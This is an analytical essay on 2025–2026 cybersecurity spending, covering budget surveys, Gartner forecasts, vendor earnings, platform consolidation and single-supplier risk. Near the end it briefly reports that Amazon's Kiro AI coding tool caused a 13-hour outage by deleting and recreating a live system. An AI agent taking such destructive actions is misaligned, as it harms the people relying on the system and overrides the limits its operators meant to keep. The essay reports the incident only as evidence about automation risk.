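Security has not gone that far, since buyers can run trials, read independent tests and ask other customers. But in BCG's survey, 44% of practitioners wanted stronger governance of AI and clearer evidence of its value from vendors before going further with AI-powered security tools. A survey for the security vendor Exabeam, reported in CISO Community's *AI drives security budget growth* (2026), found that AI was the leading reason for budget increases, the hardest investment to justify and the first thing companies would cut. That makes sense if buyers believe AI is important but can't measure what their AI tools do.

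A frightening event can distort a budget by making a danger seem larger than it is. If the company in the example overestimates L by a factor of four, it spends about $1.45 million, more than double the right amount. If it underestimates L by the same factor, it spends about $287,000. In this model, either mistake raises the total of spending and expected losses by about $387,000. Panicking after a news report therefore costs the company no more than equal complacency, but it brings vendors much more revenue.

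Breaches at other companies seem to drive security budgets less than vendors often suggest in their sales pitches. *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in a 2026 survey by IANS and Artico Search, only 3% of the CISOs whose budgets had grown gave a major breach in their industry as the main reason, while 48% named increased business or operational risk. The second answer could include worries prompted by news of a breach, and CISOs may prefer to attribute a budget request to risk management rather than fear. IANS also published the survey in September, so it doesn't capture any effect of the wave of attacks in October.

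Laws and insurers can require a company to spend more on security than it would choose to, and such a company then raises its spending less as the threat grows. Suppose a regulation requires the company in the example to spend $900,000, when its own best amount is $675,000. If L rises by half, the best amount rises to $849,000, which is still below the legal minimum, so the company's spending stays the same. If L doubles, the best amount rises to $995,000, and spending increases by only 11%.

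Such rules can still benefit people outside the company. *Investing in Cybersecurity* points out that the original model leaves out harm to outsiders, such as customers whose data is stolen. If outsiders stand to lose as much as the company does, the best spending for society is $995,000, but the company would choose to spend $675,000.

Many security budgets depend more on how much money a company has than on how much danger it faces. Muncaster reports that 71% of companies backed by venture capital raised their security budgets in 2026, compared with 52% of publicly listed ones. Attackers have no obvious reason to prefer start-ups, but investors expect start-ups to grow. *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025) reports that IANS and Artico Search blamed slow budget growth in 2025 on tariffs, inflation and interest rates. Security's share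 of IT budgets also fell that year from 11.9% to 10.9%, after rising steadily since 2020. The researchers thought this was probably because companies were spending more on AI and cloud computing.

In 2026, Gary Brickhouse, the CISO of the security company GuidePoint, said that many organisations had not yet provided more money to protect their use of AI, which they often adopt to cut costs. He thought security teams were concentrating for now on preventing the most catastrophic outcomes (Alspach, 2026, *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027*).

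### Reconciling the growth figures

Security spending is growing by 5% a year or by more than 12%, depending on which of the three figures most often quoted by commentators is used.

| | IANS and Artico Search | BCG and GLG | Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 5% in 2026, 4% in 2025 | 12% in 2025 | 12.7% in 2026 |
| Basis | About 500 American security executives | 302 security leaders worldwide | Analysts' forecast |
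| Date | Published in September 2026 | Survey in March 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| What grows | The average company's security budget, including wages | A company's spending on cybersecurity | All money spent worldwide on security products and services, excluding wages |

The 5% and the 12% cover different years. For 2025 the gap is wider, at 4% against 12%. BCG also asked about 2026 budgets, but it ran its survey in March, when the answers were still largely plans. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so none of the respondents could have been reacting to that model. BCG emphasized that growth in 2025 exceeded the 7% that CISOs had expected. But the 7% came from 300 people surveyed in May 2025 and the 12% from 302 surveyed ten months later, so part of the gap between expected and actual growth may come from differences between the two groups.

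Averages can also differ widely without anyone making a mistake. Imagine nine companies that each spend $1 million on security and raise it by 2%, and a tenth that spends $30 million and raises it by 15%. The average of the ten growth rates is

(9 × 2% + 15%) / 10 = 3.3%.

Total spending, however, rises 12%, from $39 million to $43.68 million. A survey that weights every company equally would show a 3.3% increase, while a market researcher who adds up the dollars would report 12%. The budgets in this example are at the two ends of the range IANS found.

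This probably explains some of the gap between IANS and Gartner, but budget growth also slowed at large companies in 2025. That finding comes from IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), which draws on 355 CISOs at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

It explains even less of the gap between IANS and BCG, because both asked companies about the change in their own spending. A more likely cause is the number of companies in each sample whose budgets did not grow at all. In IANS's 2026 survey, 45% of budgets rose, 45% stayed flat and 10% fell. If the average of all of them was 5%, the budgets that rose must have gone up by at least

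5% / 0.45 ≈ 11%

on average, and by more once the cuts are taken into account. That is close to BCG's 12%. BCG found that over 80% of its respondents were still increasing their budgets into 2027, so its sample seems to contain few companies like the half or so of IANS's that had no increase. Companies that are doing well, or that have venture capital behind them, may be more common in it.

Gartner's total, unlike IANS's, leaves out staff wages, and companies have been shifting money from staff to software. Software made up 29% of the average security budget in IANS's 2025 survey and 35% in 2026. If the average budget was 100 in 2025, it was 105 in 2026, and software spending rose from 29 to 36.75. That is an increase of 27%, while spending on everything else, including wages, fell by about 4%. These figures are rough because different companies answered each year. AI tools made up 3% of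 the 2026 budget, but even without them, software spending would have risen by 16%. A 5% increase in security budgets can therefore raise vendors' sales by much more than 5%.

Gartner's own total contains a similar difference between products and services. *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast*, an analysis on Software Strategies Blog, calculates that products must be growing by about 14.5%, since services, which make up 37.8% of the market, are growing by 9.8%. Gartner's total also includes spending outside CISOs' budgets. Lagonsin notes that some companies pay for AI security out of their IT, data or innovation budgets.

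Higher prices account for part of the growth in all these figures. When budgets rose by 4% in 2025, IANS's research director, Nick Kakolowski, pointed to recent price increases, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates*. If a company's vendors raise their prices by 5% and its budget grows by 5%, the vendors earn more but the company is no better protected.

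Many headlines use a different measure, the share of companies that plan to spend more. WisBusiness' *Survey finds cybersecurity investments on the rise amid AI growth* (2026) puts it at 78% among technology leaders, and Business Standard's *Indian enterprises expect cybersecurity budgets to rise in FY27* (2026) puts it at 96% among Indian executives. This measure counts a company that adds 1% the same as one that adds 50%. Many of the answers are also expectations. The survey for Exabeam found in February that 95% of organisations were increasing their spending for 2026, and 74% were increasing it by at least 10%. Later in the year, IANS's respondents reported increases at only 45% of companies. Different countries and job titles may explain some of the gap, but Exabeam sells security software and stood to benefit from a higher number.

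Ratios to revenue can mislead too. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports the 2026 benchmark from RH-ISAC, through which retailers and hotels share information about threats. In that benchmark, average security spending rose by nearly a third, from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue. But IT spending averaged 3.9% of revenue and security averaged 5.8% of the IT budget, which together imply security spending of only 0.23% of revenue. Averages taken over different companies can be inconsistent like this, so the increase is weak evidence that a typical retailer spent a third more.

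### Whether spending has sped up

In IANS's 2026 survey, 69% of CISOs named AI as their main priority for new spending. This shows where extra money would go, but not why a company would provide it, and more than half of the companies had no increase to allocate. "AI" also covers several kinds of purchase. A company may buy a tool that uses AI to sort alarms, or protection for its own chatbots, without being any more worried about attackers who use AI. BCG attributed the growth in budgets largely to companies' need to secure their own AI systems. Vendors benefit from that need, but it would exist even if criminals did not use language models.

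IANS has the longest comparable series on security budgets, and it shows no strong acceleration. Budget growth fell from 17% in 2022 to 8% in 2024 and 4% in 2025, according to Kevin Townsend of SecurityWeek. It rose to 5% in 2026, but rounding and a change of respondents could account for most of that increase. The share of companies that raised their budgets fell from 62% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 45% in 2026, so growth now comes from fewer companies making larger increases.

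Gartner's forecasts point to a modest acceleration in security spending. In September 2025, *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) projected that spending would grow by 11.6% in 2026, at constant exchange rates, to $244 billion. A year later, Gartner raised its forecast to 12.7% and $247.5 billion. If AI had caused the entire revision, it would have added about one percentage point of growth and $3.5 billion, or 1.4% of the market. Some of the revision must have other causes, such as the rising price of memory chips, which firewall makers have passed on to customers. Gartner expects growth to slow to 11.2% in 2027.

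In the Gordon-Loeb example, raising spending by 5% is right if the potential loss has grown by about 9%, and raising it by 12% is right if the loss has grown by about 22%. Chubb's insurance claims suggest that the cost of attacks on large companies grew by a third in 2025, which in the example would justify spending 18% more. By that comparison, the average company has raised its spending too little, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one insurer's claims and a hypothetical company.

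Annual growth in total spending has therefore probably risen by about one percentage point since AI became the main priority, and there is no good evidence that fear of AI-driven attacks caused the increase. The shift from wages to software is much larger and helps vendors, but it can't continue at this rate for many years, because software still needs people to run it and most CISOs already say they are short of staff.

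None of these figures could include a reaction to the attacks of October 2026. The 2027 budgets will be the first to reflect them. In the IANS survey, 64% of CISOs already expected their budgets to increase in 2027, and 8% expected a cut. If they are right, and the companies that raise their budgets do so by about as much as in 2026, average growth will be between 7% and 8%. That would be faster than in 2025 or 2026, but no faster than in 2024.

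## Which security products are gaining

Companies have been moving money from wages to software, so vendors can sell more even when security budgets grow slowly. Whether vendors owe those sales to AI-driven threats depends on what customers are buying. It is hard to tell from headlines what they are buying, because vendors, forecasters and journalists use "AI security" to mean three different things.

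### Three meanings of "AI security"

To defend against attackers who use AI, a company might buy better email protection against AI-written phishing, or identity management to guard against stolen passwords. These products also stop attackers who don't use AI, so a vendor's accounts don't show how much of its revenue came from fear of AI.

Some security products protect a company's own AI systems, which Gartner calls "securing AI". For example, a bank whose chatbot can look up balances has to stop customers from tricking the chatbot into revealing someone else's balance. The bank may also want to know which employees are pasting client files into public chatbots.

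The phrase can also refer to ordinary security products with AI features, such as a tool that uses a model to sort alarms. Gartner calls these "AI-amplified". A customer can get one by renewing a subscription after the vendor has added AI to the product.

Gartner publishes forecasts for securing AI and for AI-amplified products, but neither measures defence against attackers who use AI.

| Worldwide spending ($bn) | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
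|---|---|---|---|
| Securing AI | 2.8 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| AI-amplified products and services | 48.5 | 81.2 | 204.5 |
| Whole security market | 247.5 | 276.1 | 372.8 |

Gartner (2026) expects spending on securing AI to grow by 69% in 2027, but that would only raise it from about 1% of the market to about 2%. AI-amplified spending is much larger because it includes money that companies already spend, as Louis Columbus of Software Strategies Blog stresses in *Gartner’s AI security forecast exposes 162x services growth that still trails software*. If a vendor adds a chatbot to its firewall software and a customer renews at the old price, the subscription now counts as AI-amplified spending.

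Between 2026 and 2030, AI-amplified spending is forecast to grow by $156 billion, but the whole market by only $125 billion. These forecasts imply that spending on everything else will fall by about $31 billion. This seems to be mostly because vendors will add AI to products that lack it today, which moves spending on those products into the AI-amplified category.

Other forecasters define the market differently. IDC, a competitor of Gartner's, puts spending on securing AI at $58.3 billion in 2027, twelve times Gartner's $4.8 billion. Columbus thinks IDC may be including security tools that merely use AI. Published figures for the "AI security market" in 2027 therefore range from $4.8 billion to $81.2 billion.

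Some statements mix the meanings within a sentence. Gartner analyst Shailendra Upadhyay attributed the growth in securing AI partly to companies' need to "strengthen defenses against sophisticated cyberthreats", which is a reason to buy almost any security product. According to the headline of *Palo Alto(PANW.US)Q4电话会* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, Palo Alto Networks' "AI security ARR" jumped 63%. The company calls this measure Next-Generation Security ARR, and it covers nearly everything Palo Alto sells except hardware, older subscriptions attached to hardware, and professional services. Much of the 63% increase came from acquisitions.

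A change of definition can look like a rise in demand. In June 2026 Gartner raised its 2030 forecast for the whole market by $19.5 billion. It had just begun to include spending on securing AI, and Columbus calculated that the forecast for the category containing it rose by $20.3 billion. Gartner slightly lowered its forecast for the rest of the market.

### Where buyers say the money is going

In September 2026, The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reported that buyers at big companies had significantly raised planned spending on systems that monitor how employees use AI and on AI models that detect vulnerabilities. Monitoring employees helps secure AI and has little to do with criminals. The models are a response to the danger of attack, but some of the spending on them could go to AI laboratories rather than security vendors.

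In BCG's March survey, conducted before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, more than half of the CISOs planned to spend more on cloud security, data security and threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. Few companies had bought much protection for their own AI. According to BCG's slides, 19% monitored employees' use of unapproved AI tools, and 24% were trying this out. Only 16% could detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, and 27% were trying out ways to detect it. If most of those trials become purchases, the number of companies using these protections will roughly double, so Gartner's forecast of rapid growth from a small base is plausible.

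IANS's figures show a similar gap between intentions and purchases, since most CISOs named AI as their main priority for new spending but AI tools made up only 3% of the average budget.

Many buyers had not decided what to buy. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) reported in August that executives with new budgets were choosing between attack simulation, tools that discover vulnerabilities, penetration testing (hiring people to attempt a break-in) and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). Much of the money for the last two goes to people rather than to software vendors. Companies can also respond without buying anything. After a run of incidents in October, the head of the start-up Atomicwork told about 30 engineers to stop their other work and focus on security, according to The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’*. This took a lot of working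 time but would not add to any vendor's revenue.

Gartner's forecast for 2027 shows more broadly where money is going. The table uses Columbus's reworking of the forecast and includes only some of the categories.

| Category | Spending in 2027 ($bn) | Growth | Added ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 101.7 | 9% | 8.2 |
| Cloud security | 20.8 | 25% | 4.2 |
| Endpoint protection | 24.2 | 14% | 2.9 |
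| Firewalls | 22.4 | 14% | 2.7 |
| Identity management | 25.5 | 9% | 2.0 |
| Securing AI | 4.8 | 69% | 1.9 |
| Zero trust network access | 3.7 | 22% | 0.7 |
| Threat intelligence | 3.7 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Vulnerability assessment | 4.6 | 13% | 0.5 |
| Whole market | 276.1 | 12% | 28.7 |

Securing AI accounts for about 7% of new spending, though it makes up only 2% of the market. Cloud security accounts for twice as much, but companies need more of it whenever they move programs and data to rented servers, regardless of what attackers do. Threat intelligence, perhaps the category most closely tied to fear of attackers, accounts for only 2% of new spending.

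### What seventeen vendors sold

Vendors' sales are better evidence of demand than buyers' plans. In *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast*, published in November 2026, Columbus compared the latest quarterly results of 17 listed vendors. The quarters ended between July and early October, so the results barely reflect the October attacks. The median vendor's revenue grew 17.3% in a year, and ten of the 17 grew faster than the 12.7% Gartner forecast for the whole market.

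The next table compares some vendors with Gartner's 2026 forecasts for the kinds of product they mainly sell. The match is loose because most vendors sell several kinds.

| Product | Gartner's growth forecast | Vendors' growth |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint protection | 14.5% | CrowdStrike 26%, SentinelOne 21% |
| Secure access service edge | 31.4% | Netskope 29%, Zscaler 25% |
| Data security | 13.0% | Rubrik 38%, Varonis 17% |
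| Identity governance | 14.0% | SailPoint 17% |
| Access management | 13.3% | Okta 11% |
| Firewalls | 16.1% | Fortinet's products 37%, Check Point's products −19% |
| Vulnerability management | 15.7% | Qualys 11%, Tenable 9.5%, Rapid7 −2.5% |

(Secure access service edge combines network connections and security checks in one cloud service.)

The idea that attackers drive demand fits endpoint protection better than most of these products, because endpoint protection stops intruders on the machines they reach. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne both outgrew the segment, so some of their growth came from taking market share from competitors. But growth was not clearly speeding up at the most successful vendors. At four of the five fastest-growing companies, forward-looking measures such as annual recurring revenue (ARR) were growing more slowly than revenue.

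Listed vendors were growing faster in 2022. According to Gartner's series, their growth fell from 23.8% in the second quarter of that year to 10.9% at the end of 2024, then recovered to 17.8% by the second quarter of 2026. The recovery began in early 2025, more than a year before Mythos Preview, so that model and its successors cannot have started it.

The 17 companies' combined quarterly revenue rose by $2.53 billion, to $14.22 billion. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and CrowdStrike received 61% of the increase. They already had 46% of the group's revenue a year earlier, so they would have received 46% of the increase if every company had grown at the same rate.

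### Growth that Palo Alto bought

Palo Alto accounts for $874 million of the increase, more than Fortinet and CrowdStrike combined. Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported revenue of $3,410 million for the quarter to July, up from $2,536 million, which confirms Columbus's figure. But the company had bought CyberArk, a large identity management vendor, in February. CyberArk's customers were already paying for its products, so counting their payments as Palo Alto's revenue did not increase global security spending.

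Palo Alto Networks did not report how fast its revenue would have grown without acquiring CyberArk, but other figures from its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) give a rough idea. Executives said that Next-Generation Security ARR grew 60% in the year to April, or 28% without CyberArk and Chronosphere, another recent acquisition. Contracted future revenue grew 36%, or 22% without the two companies.

These underlying rates had not improved since the previous autumn. In the quarter to October 2025, before the CyberArk deal, Palo Alto Networks (2025) had reported 29% growth in the same ARR measure and 24% growth in contracted future revenue. Chief executive Nikesh Arora nevertheless spoke in June of "accelerating organic bookings growth" (new orders excluding acquisitions). The company's results announcement quoted him linking this growth to customers who wanted to secure their own AI. Both may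 be true, since new orders can speed up before ARR does. Even by Arora's account, though, customers were buying products to secure their own AI at least as much as to defend against AI-driven attacks.

Excluding CyberArk, Palo Alto's revenue growth was probably in the high teens. In late 2025 the company forecast 14% growth for the year to July 2026, excluding CyberArk, according to Quartr's *Palo Alto Networks (PANW) Q1 2026 earnings summary*. Actual growth was 24%, which included CyberArk for almost half the year. Revenue from Palo Alto's largest business, network and AI security, grew by 17%. If the company's revenue had grown by 18% in the last quarter instead of 34%, the three leading vendors' share of the added dollars would have been 53% instead of 61%.

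Acquisitions affect other vendors' figures too. Zscaler's annual recurring revenue grew by 25%, but $141 million of that revenue came from Red Canary, a company it had bought. Without Red Canary, growth would have been about 20%.

Palo Alto has since published results for the quarter to 31 October 2026, which included that month's wave of attacks. Revenue rose 39%, still helped by CyberArk, according to secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026). The company's own forecast is a more informative comparison because it already allowed for CyberArk. Palo Alto had expected about $450 million of net new ARR from its next-generation products and got $630 million, 40% more.

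The company also raised its ARR forecast for July 2027 by about $375 million, twice the amount by which it beat the October forecast, so its managers apparently don't think customers merely bought early. This is promising for the vendors, but companies often set forecasts they expect to beat, and one quarter at one company can't show whether the demand will last.

### How much slow-growing services explain

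The combined revenue of the 17 vendors grew by 21.6%, 8.9 percentage points faster than the security market as Gartner defines it. Excluding slow-growing services raises the market's growth to about 14.5% and narrows the gap by 1.8 points. Palo Alto, including its acquisitions, accounts for another 3.6 points.

Most of the remaining 3.5 points probably come from the choice of companies. The 17 exclude Cisco and Microsoft, and many of the younger cloud companies on the list were able to go public because they were growing fast. The group's annual revenue equals about 23% of Gartner's market, and that figure includes Cloudflare's non-security sales.

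For the median vendor, the gap is 4.6 points, and services explain about two-fifths of it. An investor who compares a vendor's growth with Gartner's 12.7% will therefore overestimate how well the vendor is doing against its competitors. The 14.5% figure for products is a fairer comparison.

### From specialists to platforms

Companies have also been replacing products from many specialist vendors with one vendor's platform. In BCG's survey, most CISOs had already reduced the number of vendors they used in 18 of 24 product categories. Gartner expects 52% of organisations to use fewer than ten security tools by 2029, up from 21% in 2025. Palo Alto signed about 220 additional platform deals in the quarter to July, a record and more than twice as many as when it began reporting them two years earlier, according to 金融界.

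A platform vendor can grow through consolidation while its customers spend less. Suppose a company pays five specialist vendors $200,000 a year each, then replaces them all with a platform that costs $800,000 a year. The platform vendor gains $800,000 in annual recurring revenue, the specialists lose $1 million, and the company's spending falls by $200,000. BCG found that experienced security teams mostly consolidate to reduce complexity, and less experienced ones to save money. Both reasons can apply without a new threat.

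The sales figures support the shift only weakly. The seven vendors with yearly revenue of at least $3 billion had median growth of 25%, compared with 17% for the seven below $1.5 billion. But the correlation between size and growth across all 17 was only 0.31, or 0.18 without Palo Alto, which could easily be due to chance with so few companies. A vendor's size also doesn't show whether it sells a platform. Check Point sells a broad range of products and its revenue fell by 1%, while Rubrik, which specialises in protecting and recovering data, grew by 38%.

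BCG warned that medium-sized vendors might be most at risk, because buyers may keep the best specialist and the main platform but drop the vendors in between. Columbus's middle group did have the lowest median growth, at 9%, but it contains only three companies, one of which is Rubrik.

### More flaws, but slow sales for specialists

Vulnerability management tools help companies deal with software flaws. The three listed specialists in these tools all fell short of the 15.7% growth that Gartner forecasts for the segment, and one of them, Rapid7, shrank, even though AI models found tens of thousands of flaws in 2026.

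Part of the explanation is that these tools do a different job from a model like Mythos Preview. The model searches a program's code for unknown flaws, while a vulnerability scanner checks a company's machines for published ones. When a new flaw becomes public, the scanner's maker adds a check for it, which customers usually get as part of their subscription. Customers tend to pay by the number of machines they scan, so the number of known flaws can double without raising their bills.

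Customers may not need a longer list of flaws, either. Columbus reports in another post that Gartner argues testing patches and managing the resulting changes now hold companies back more than installing the patches does. Gartner also found that 52% of organisations rank flaws only by a standard severity score, without considering whether attackers are using them. Such companies could benefit from software that picks out the few flaws that matter in their own network, but it would need detailed information about that network.

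Platform vendors often have this knowledge because their software runs on the company's laptops and servers. Gartner names CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palo Alto and ServiceNow as competitors of the specialists, and Columbus thinks platforms are absorbing the business. The growth figures are consistent with this view. If specialists made half of the segment's sales and grew by 9.5%, other vendors' sales would have to grow by about 22% for the segment to grow by 15.7%. But the specialists' share is uncertain, and Gartner's forecast could be too high.

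Revenue may understate current demand because vendors record subscription revenue gradually. Qualys's current billings, which measure what it has invoiced customers, rose by 14% while its revenue rose by 11%. Tenable's contracted revenue for the coming year rose by 11.7%, also faster than its revenue. These figures suggest that growth will pick up somewhat at both companies, though not to Gartner's rate. Rapid7 shows little sign of a recovery, as its ARR fell by 2.2%. The rush to patch has created plenty of work for companies, but so far it has not sharply increased these vendors' sales.

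### Why firewalls are selling

Firewalls, one of the oldest security products, had some of the fastest growth in 2026. Fortinet's product revenue, which comes mostly from firewalls, rose 37% from a year earlier to $765 million in its latest quarter, while its service revenue rose 12.7%. Products accounted for about $207 million of the $354 million increase in Fortinet's quarterly revenue.

Palo Alto's product revenue, which comes mainly from hardware, rose by 28.6% in the quarter to July. S&P Global's *Palo Alto postQ* (2026) found that this revenue was 8.4% above analysts' expectations, while subscription and support revenue matched them. Products beat expectations by about $57 million, which accounted for all of the quarter's revenue surprise. The unexpected revenue therefore came from hardware, although some investors took the result as evidence of booming demand for AI security.

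Gartner attributes the growth partly to AI data centres, whose builders need powerful firewalls to handle enormous amounts of traffic. Higher firewall prices, caused by dearer memory chips, could also explain a large part of a surge like Fortinet's. If a vendor raises its prices by 15% and sells 19% more firewalls, its revenue grows by

1.15 × 1.19 − 1 ≈ 37%.

Customers who expect another price rise also have a reason to buy early, and that would reduce later sales.

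Another cause, which Gartner expects to matter from late 2026, is that quantum computers may eventually be able to break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Governments and companies are therefore preparing to switch to new encryption methods, but many older firewalls lack the processing power for them. Gartner expects at least 20% of its government, financial and defence buyers to upgrade in 2027.

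Gartner raised its forecast for firewall growth in 2027 from 7.8% to 13.4%, at constant exchange rates. *Gartner's $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* compared all 41 of Gartner's categories and found that only the firewall forecast had changed between June and September. The AI laboratories disclosed their models' break-ins during those months, but Gartner did not change its forecasts for endpoint protection, identity management or threat intelligence.

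Not every firewall maker has benefited. Check Point's revenue from products and licences fell by 19%, so customers are buying more but favouring some suppliers over others.

Hardware added about $371 million to the combined quarterly revenue of Fortinet and Palo Alto. If Palo Alto's underlying growth was 18%, its acquisitions added about $418 million more. Together, these account for nearly a third of the $2.53 billion that all 17 vendors added. Some customers surely bought firewalls out of fear of attacks, but a firewall in a new AI data centre is mainly part of the construction cost. Sales to these data centres depend on continued investment in AI and could fall if construction slowed, even if attacks were still increasing.

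## How vendors present themselves, and their rivalry with AI laboratories

Two of the largest security vendors, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, say that AI is making attacks faster and that customers are moving to their platforms as a result. On 18 November 2026 Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, told analysts that companies were "moving with urgency to replace disjointed tools with unified platforms", according to MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock gets a fresh AI-fueled boost from earnings* (2026).

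This argument is a good reason to buy a platform only if attacks have become faster, one supplier's products can stop fast attacks that several suppliers' products would miss, and that benefit outweighs the extra damage when the one supplier fails. It explains the vendors' sales only if customers are buying for this reason, rather than because a platform costs less.

### The results of November 2026

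Palo Alto and CrowdStrike both reported on the quarter that ended on 31 October, so their figures cover that month's wave of attacks. The table shows both companies' results. CrowdStrike's come mainly from secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026).

| | Palo Alto Networks | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.44 billion, up 39% | $1.58 billion, up 28% |
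| ARR | $9.73 billion, up 66% (next-generation products) | $6.26 billion, up 27% |
| Net new ARR | About $630 million | $419.2 million, up 58% |
| ARR from main product for guarding customers' AI | Nearly $170 million | Over $100 million |
| Forecast for the financial year | Revenue up 26–27%, previously 23–24% | Net new ARR up 45%, previously about 34% |

Palo Alto now expects revenue of $14.52 to $14.57 billion in the year to July 2027, up from $14.1 to $14.2 billion. Its finance chief, Dipak Golechha, attributed the change to the "current threat environment and demand we see ahead of us". Of the increase of about $395 million, $140 million came from the October quarter, when revenue beat the company's forecast of $3.30 to $3.31 billion, as reported by 金融界. The remaining $255 million raises the forecast for the other nine months by about 2.4%.

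Higher sales have not yet made Palo Alto more profitable under standard American accounting rules. AktienCheck's *Palo-Alto-Networks-Aktie* (2026) reports that operating profit fell from $309 million to $96 million. Net profit rose to $482 million, but only because of a $457 million tax benefit. AktienCheck also lists slower growth in annual recurring revenue (ARR) as a risk, since Palo Alto expects 26 to 27% for the full year, compared with 66% in the latest quarter. Most of that slowdown probably comes from how growth is calculated, because by July 2027 both of the figures being compared will include CyberArk's subscriptions.

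### What the companies credit for their growth

Golechha gave no separate figure for demand caused by AI-driven threats. Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, has emphasised different causes at different times. When the company reported its results, he said growth had accelerated "as customers consolidated on the Falcon platform through Falcon Flex", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). In a television interview broadcast on 2 December, he said the threat environment was probably the worst of his career and that "the tailwinds" were back.

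Falcon Flex is a payment plan in which customers commit to spending a certain amount with CrowdStrike and can then choose among its products. This commitment gives them a reason to try CrowdStrike's identity product before a competitor's, regardless of what attackers are doing. By October 2025, customers on Flex accounted for more than $1.35 billion of annual recurring revenue, according to CrowdStrike (2025), or about 27% of the total.

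That figure had grown by more than 200% in a year, but this overstates Flex's contribution to CrowdStrike's growth. The increase was at least $900 million, while the company's total ARR rose by about $920 million. Flex could have produced nearly all of that growth, but it is more likely that many existing customers moved their subscriptions to it.

The timing also suggests that fear of new AI models was not the only cause. ARR growth has sped up for five quarters in a row, starting in the autumn of 2025, months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Net new ARR grew by 73% in the first of those quarters, compared with 58% in the October 2026 quarter. However, CrowdStrike's worldwide outage of July 2024 had probably held back sales in the quarter used as the base for the 73%. In dollars, net new ARR rose by about $112 million from a year earlier in the first quarter and by $154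 million in the latest.

In June, Kurtz called the spring quarter "the Mythos moment" (CrowdStrike, 2026), but Mythos was announced only three weeks before the quarter ended. The company's forecasts are a better guide to Mythos's effect. In December 2025 CrowdStrike expected net new ARR to grow by 20% in the year to January 2027, and it now expects 45%. Managers did not foresee the extra 25 points, or did not want to promise them, before Mythos and the October attacks. Fear of attackers could explain much of the increase, but so could Flex.

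Both companies also attribute growth to customers' need to protect their own AI. CrowdStrike's product for this, Falcon Guardian, passed $100 million of ARR in its first year. Even if all of that was new spending, it was about 7% of the $1.34 billion increase in CrowdStrike's ARR over the year. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* that Palo Alto's Prisma AIRS has more than 1,000 customers after five quarters. They pay an average of less than $170,000 a year each. Each product makes up less than 2% of its maker's ARR, though both are growing quickly.

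### Whether speed favours one supplier

Suppose an intruder needs two hours to get from an employee's laptop to the customer database. One company uses separate tools and takes 50 minutes to cut the intruder off, because an analyst has to match an alarm in one product with a login record in another. A second company has its alarms and login records on one platform and takes 20 minutes. Both companies stop the attack. If AI shortens the attack to 30 minutes, only the company with the platform stops it, and if AI shortens it to 10 minutes, neither does. Faster attacks therefore favour the platform only when they take between 20 and 50 minutes.

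It isn't clear how many real attacks fall in that range. Models have made it much quicker to write exploits, and Anthropic's espionage case shows that an AI-run attack can move faster than people can type. But in Mandiant's investigations of 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. Those victims needed earlier detection, and saving half an hour afterwards would have made little difference. A platform might also help with detection, if a slightly odd login and a slightly odd program look alarming only when the same system monitors both.

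A company can also get some of this benefit while using several suppliers. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that software for coordinating different vendors' tools will become more important. CrowdStrike has for years connected its products with those of Zscaler, a separate company that controls what users and programs can reach over a network.

To stop the 10-minute attack, a platform would have to act without waiting for a person, so its mistakes would also take effect immediately. *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, from the research firm Forrester, cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a live system. Amazon blamed excessive permissions, and a security platform that can disconnect any machine in a company also needs broad permissions.

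### When the one supplier fails

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside the operating system, partly so that intruders can't switch it off, so a fault in it could crash the whole computer. The company withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

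This looks like a decisive argument against relying on one supplier, but for a single company it isn't. Suppose a company runs security programs from five vendors on every laptop, and each vendor has a 1% chance per year of sending out an update that crashes them. The chance of at least one crash is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

If one vendor's program replaces all five and is no more likely to fail than each of them was, the chance falls to 1%.

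The comparison changes if the failure is a missed intrusion. If two products from different vendors each miss 10% of intrusions, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of intrusions get past both. If the two products come from one vendor and rely on the same data, they may miss the same intrusions, and the figure could be as high as 10%. Real products fall in between, since different vendors often look for the same signs. An attacker who gets into the platform's control system is a greater danger, because they could switch off several protections with one stolen administrator password.

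Concentration does the most harm across the economy. If 1,000 companies are divided equally among ten vendors, and each vendor has a 1% yearly chance of a disastrous update, an average of ten companies go down each year. If all 1,000 use one vendor with the same chance of failure, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 go down together about once a century. That is much worse than ten separate failures of 100 companies, because repair staff are scarce and a passenger whose flight is cancelled can't switch to another airline. A company choosing a vendor has little reason to consider this harm, since most of it falls on others.

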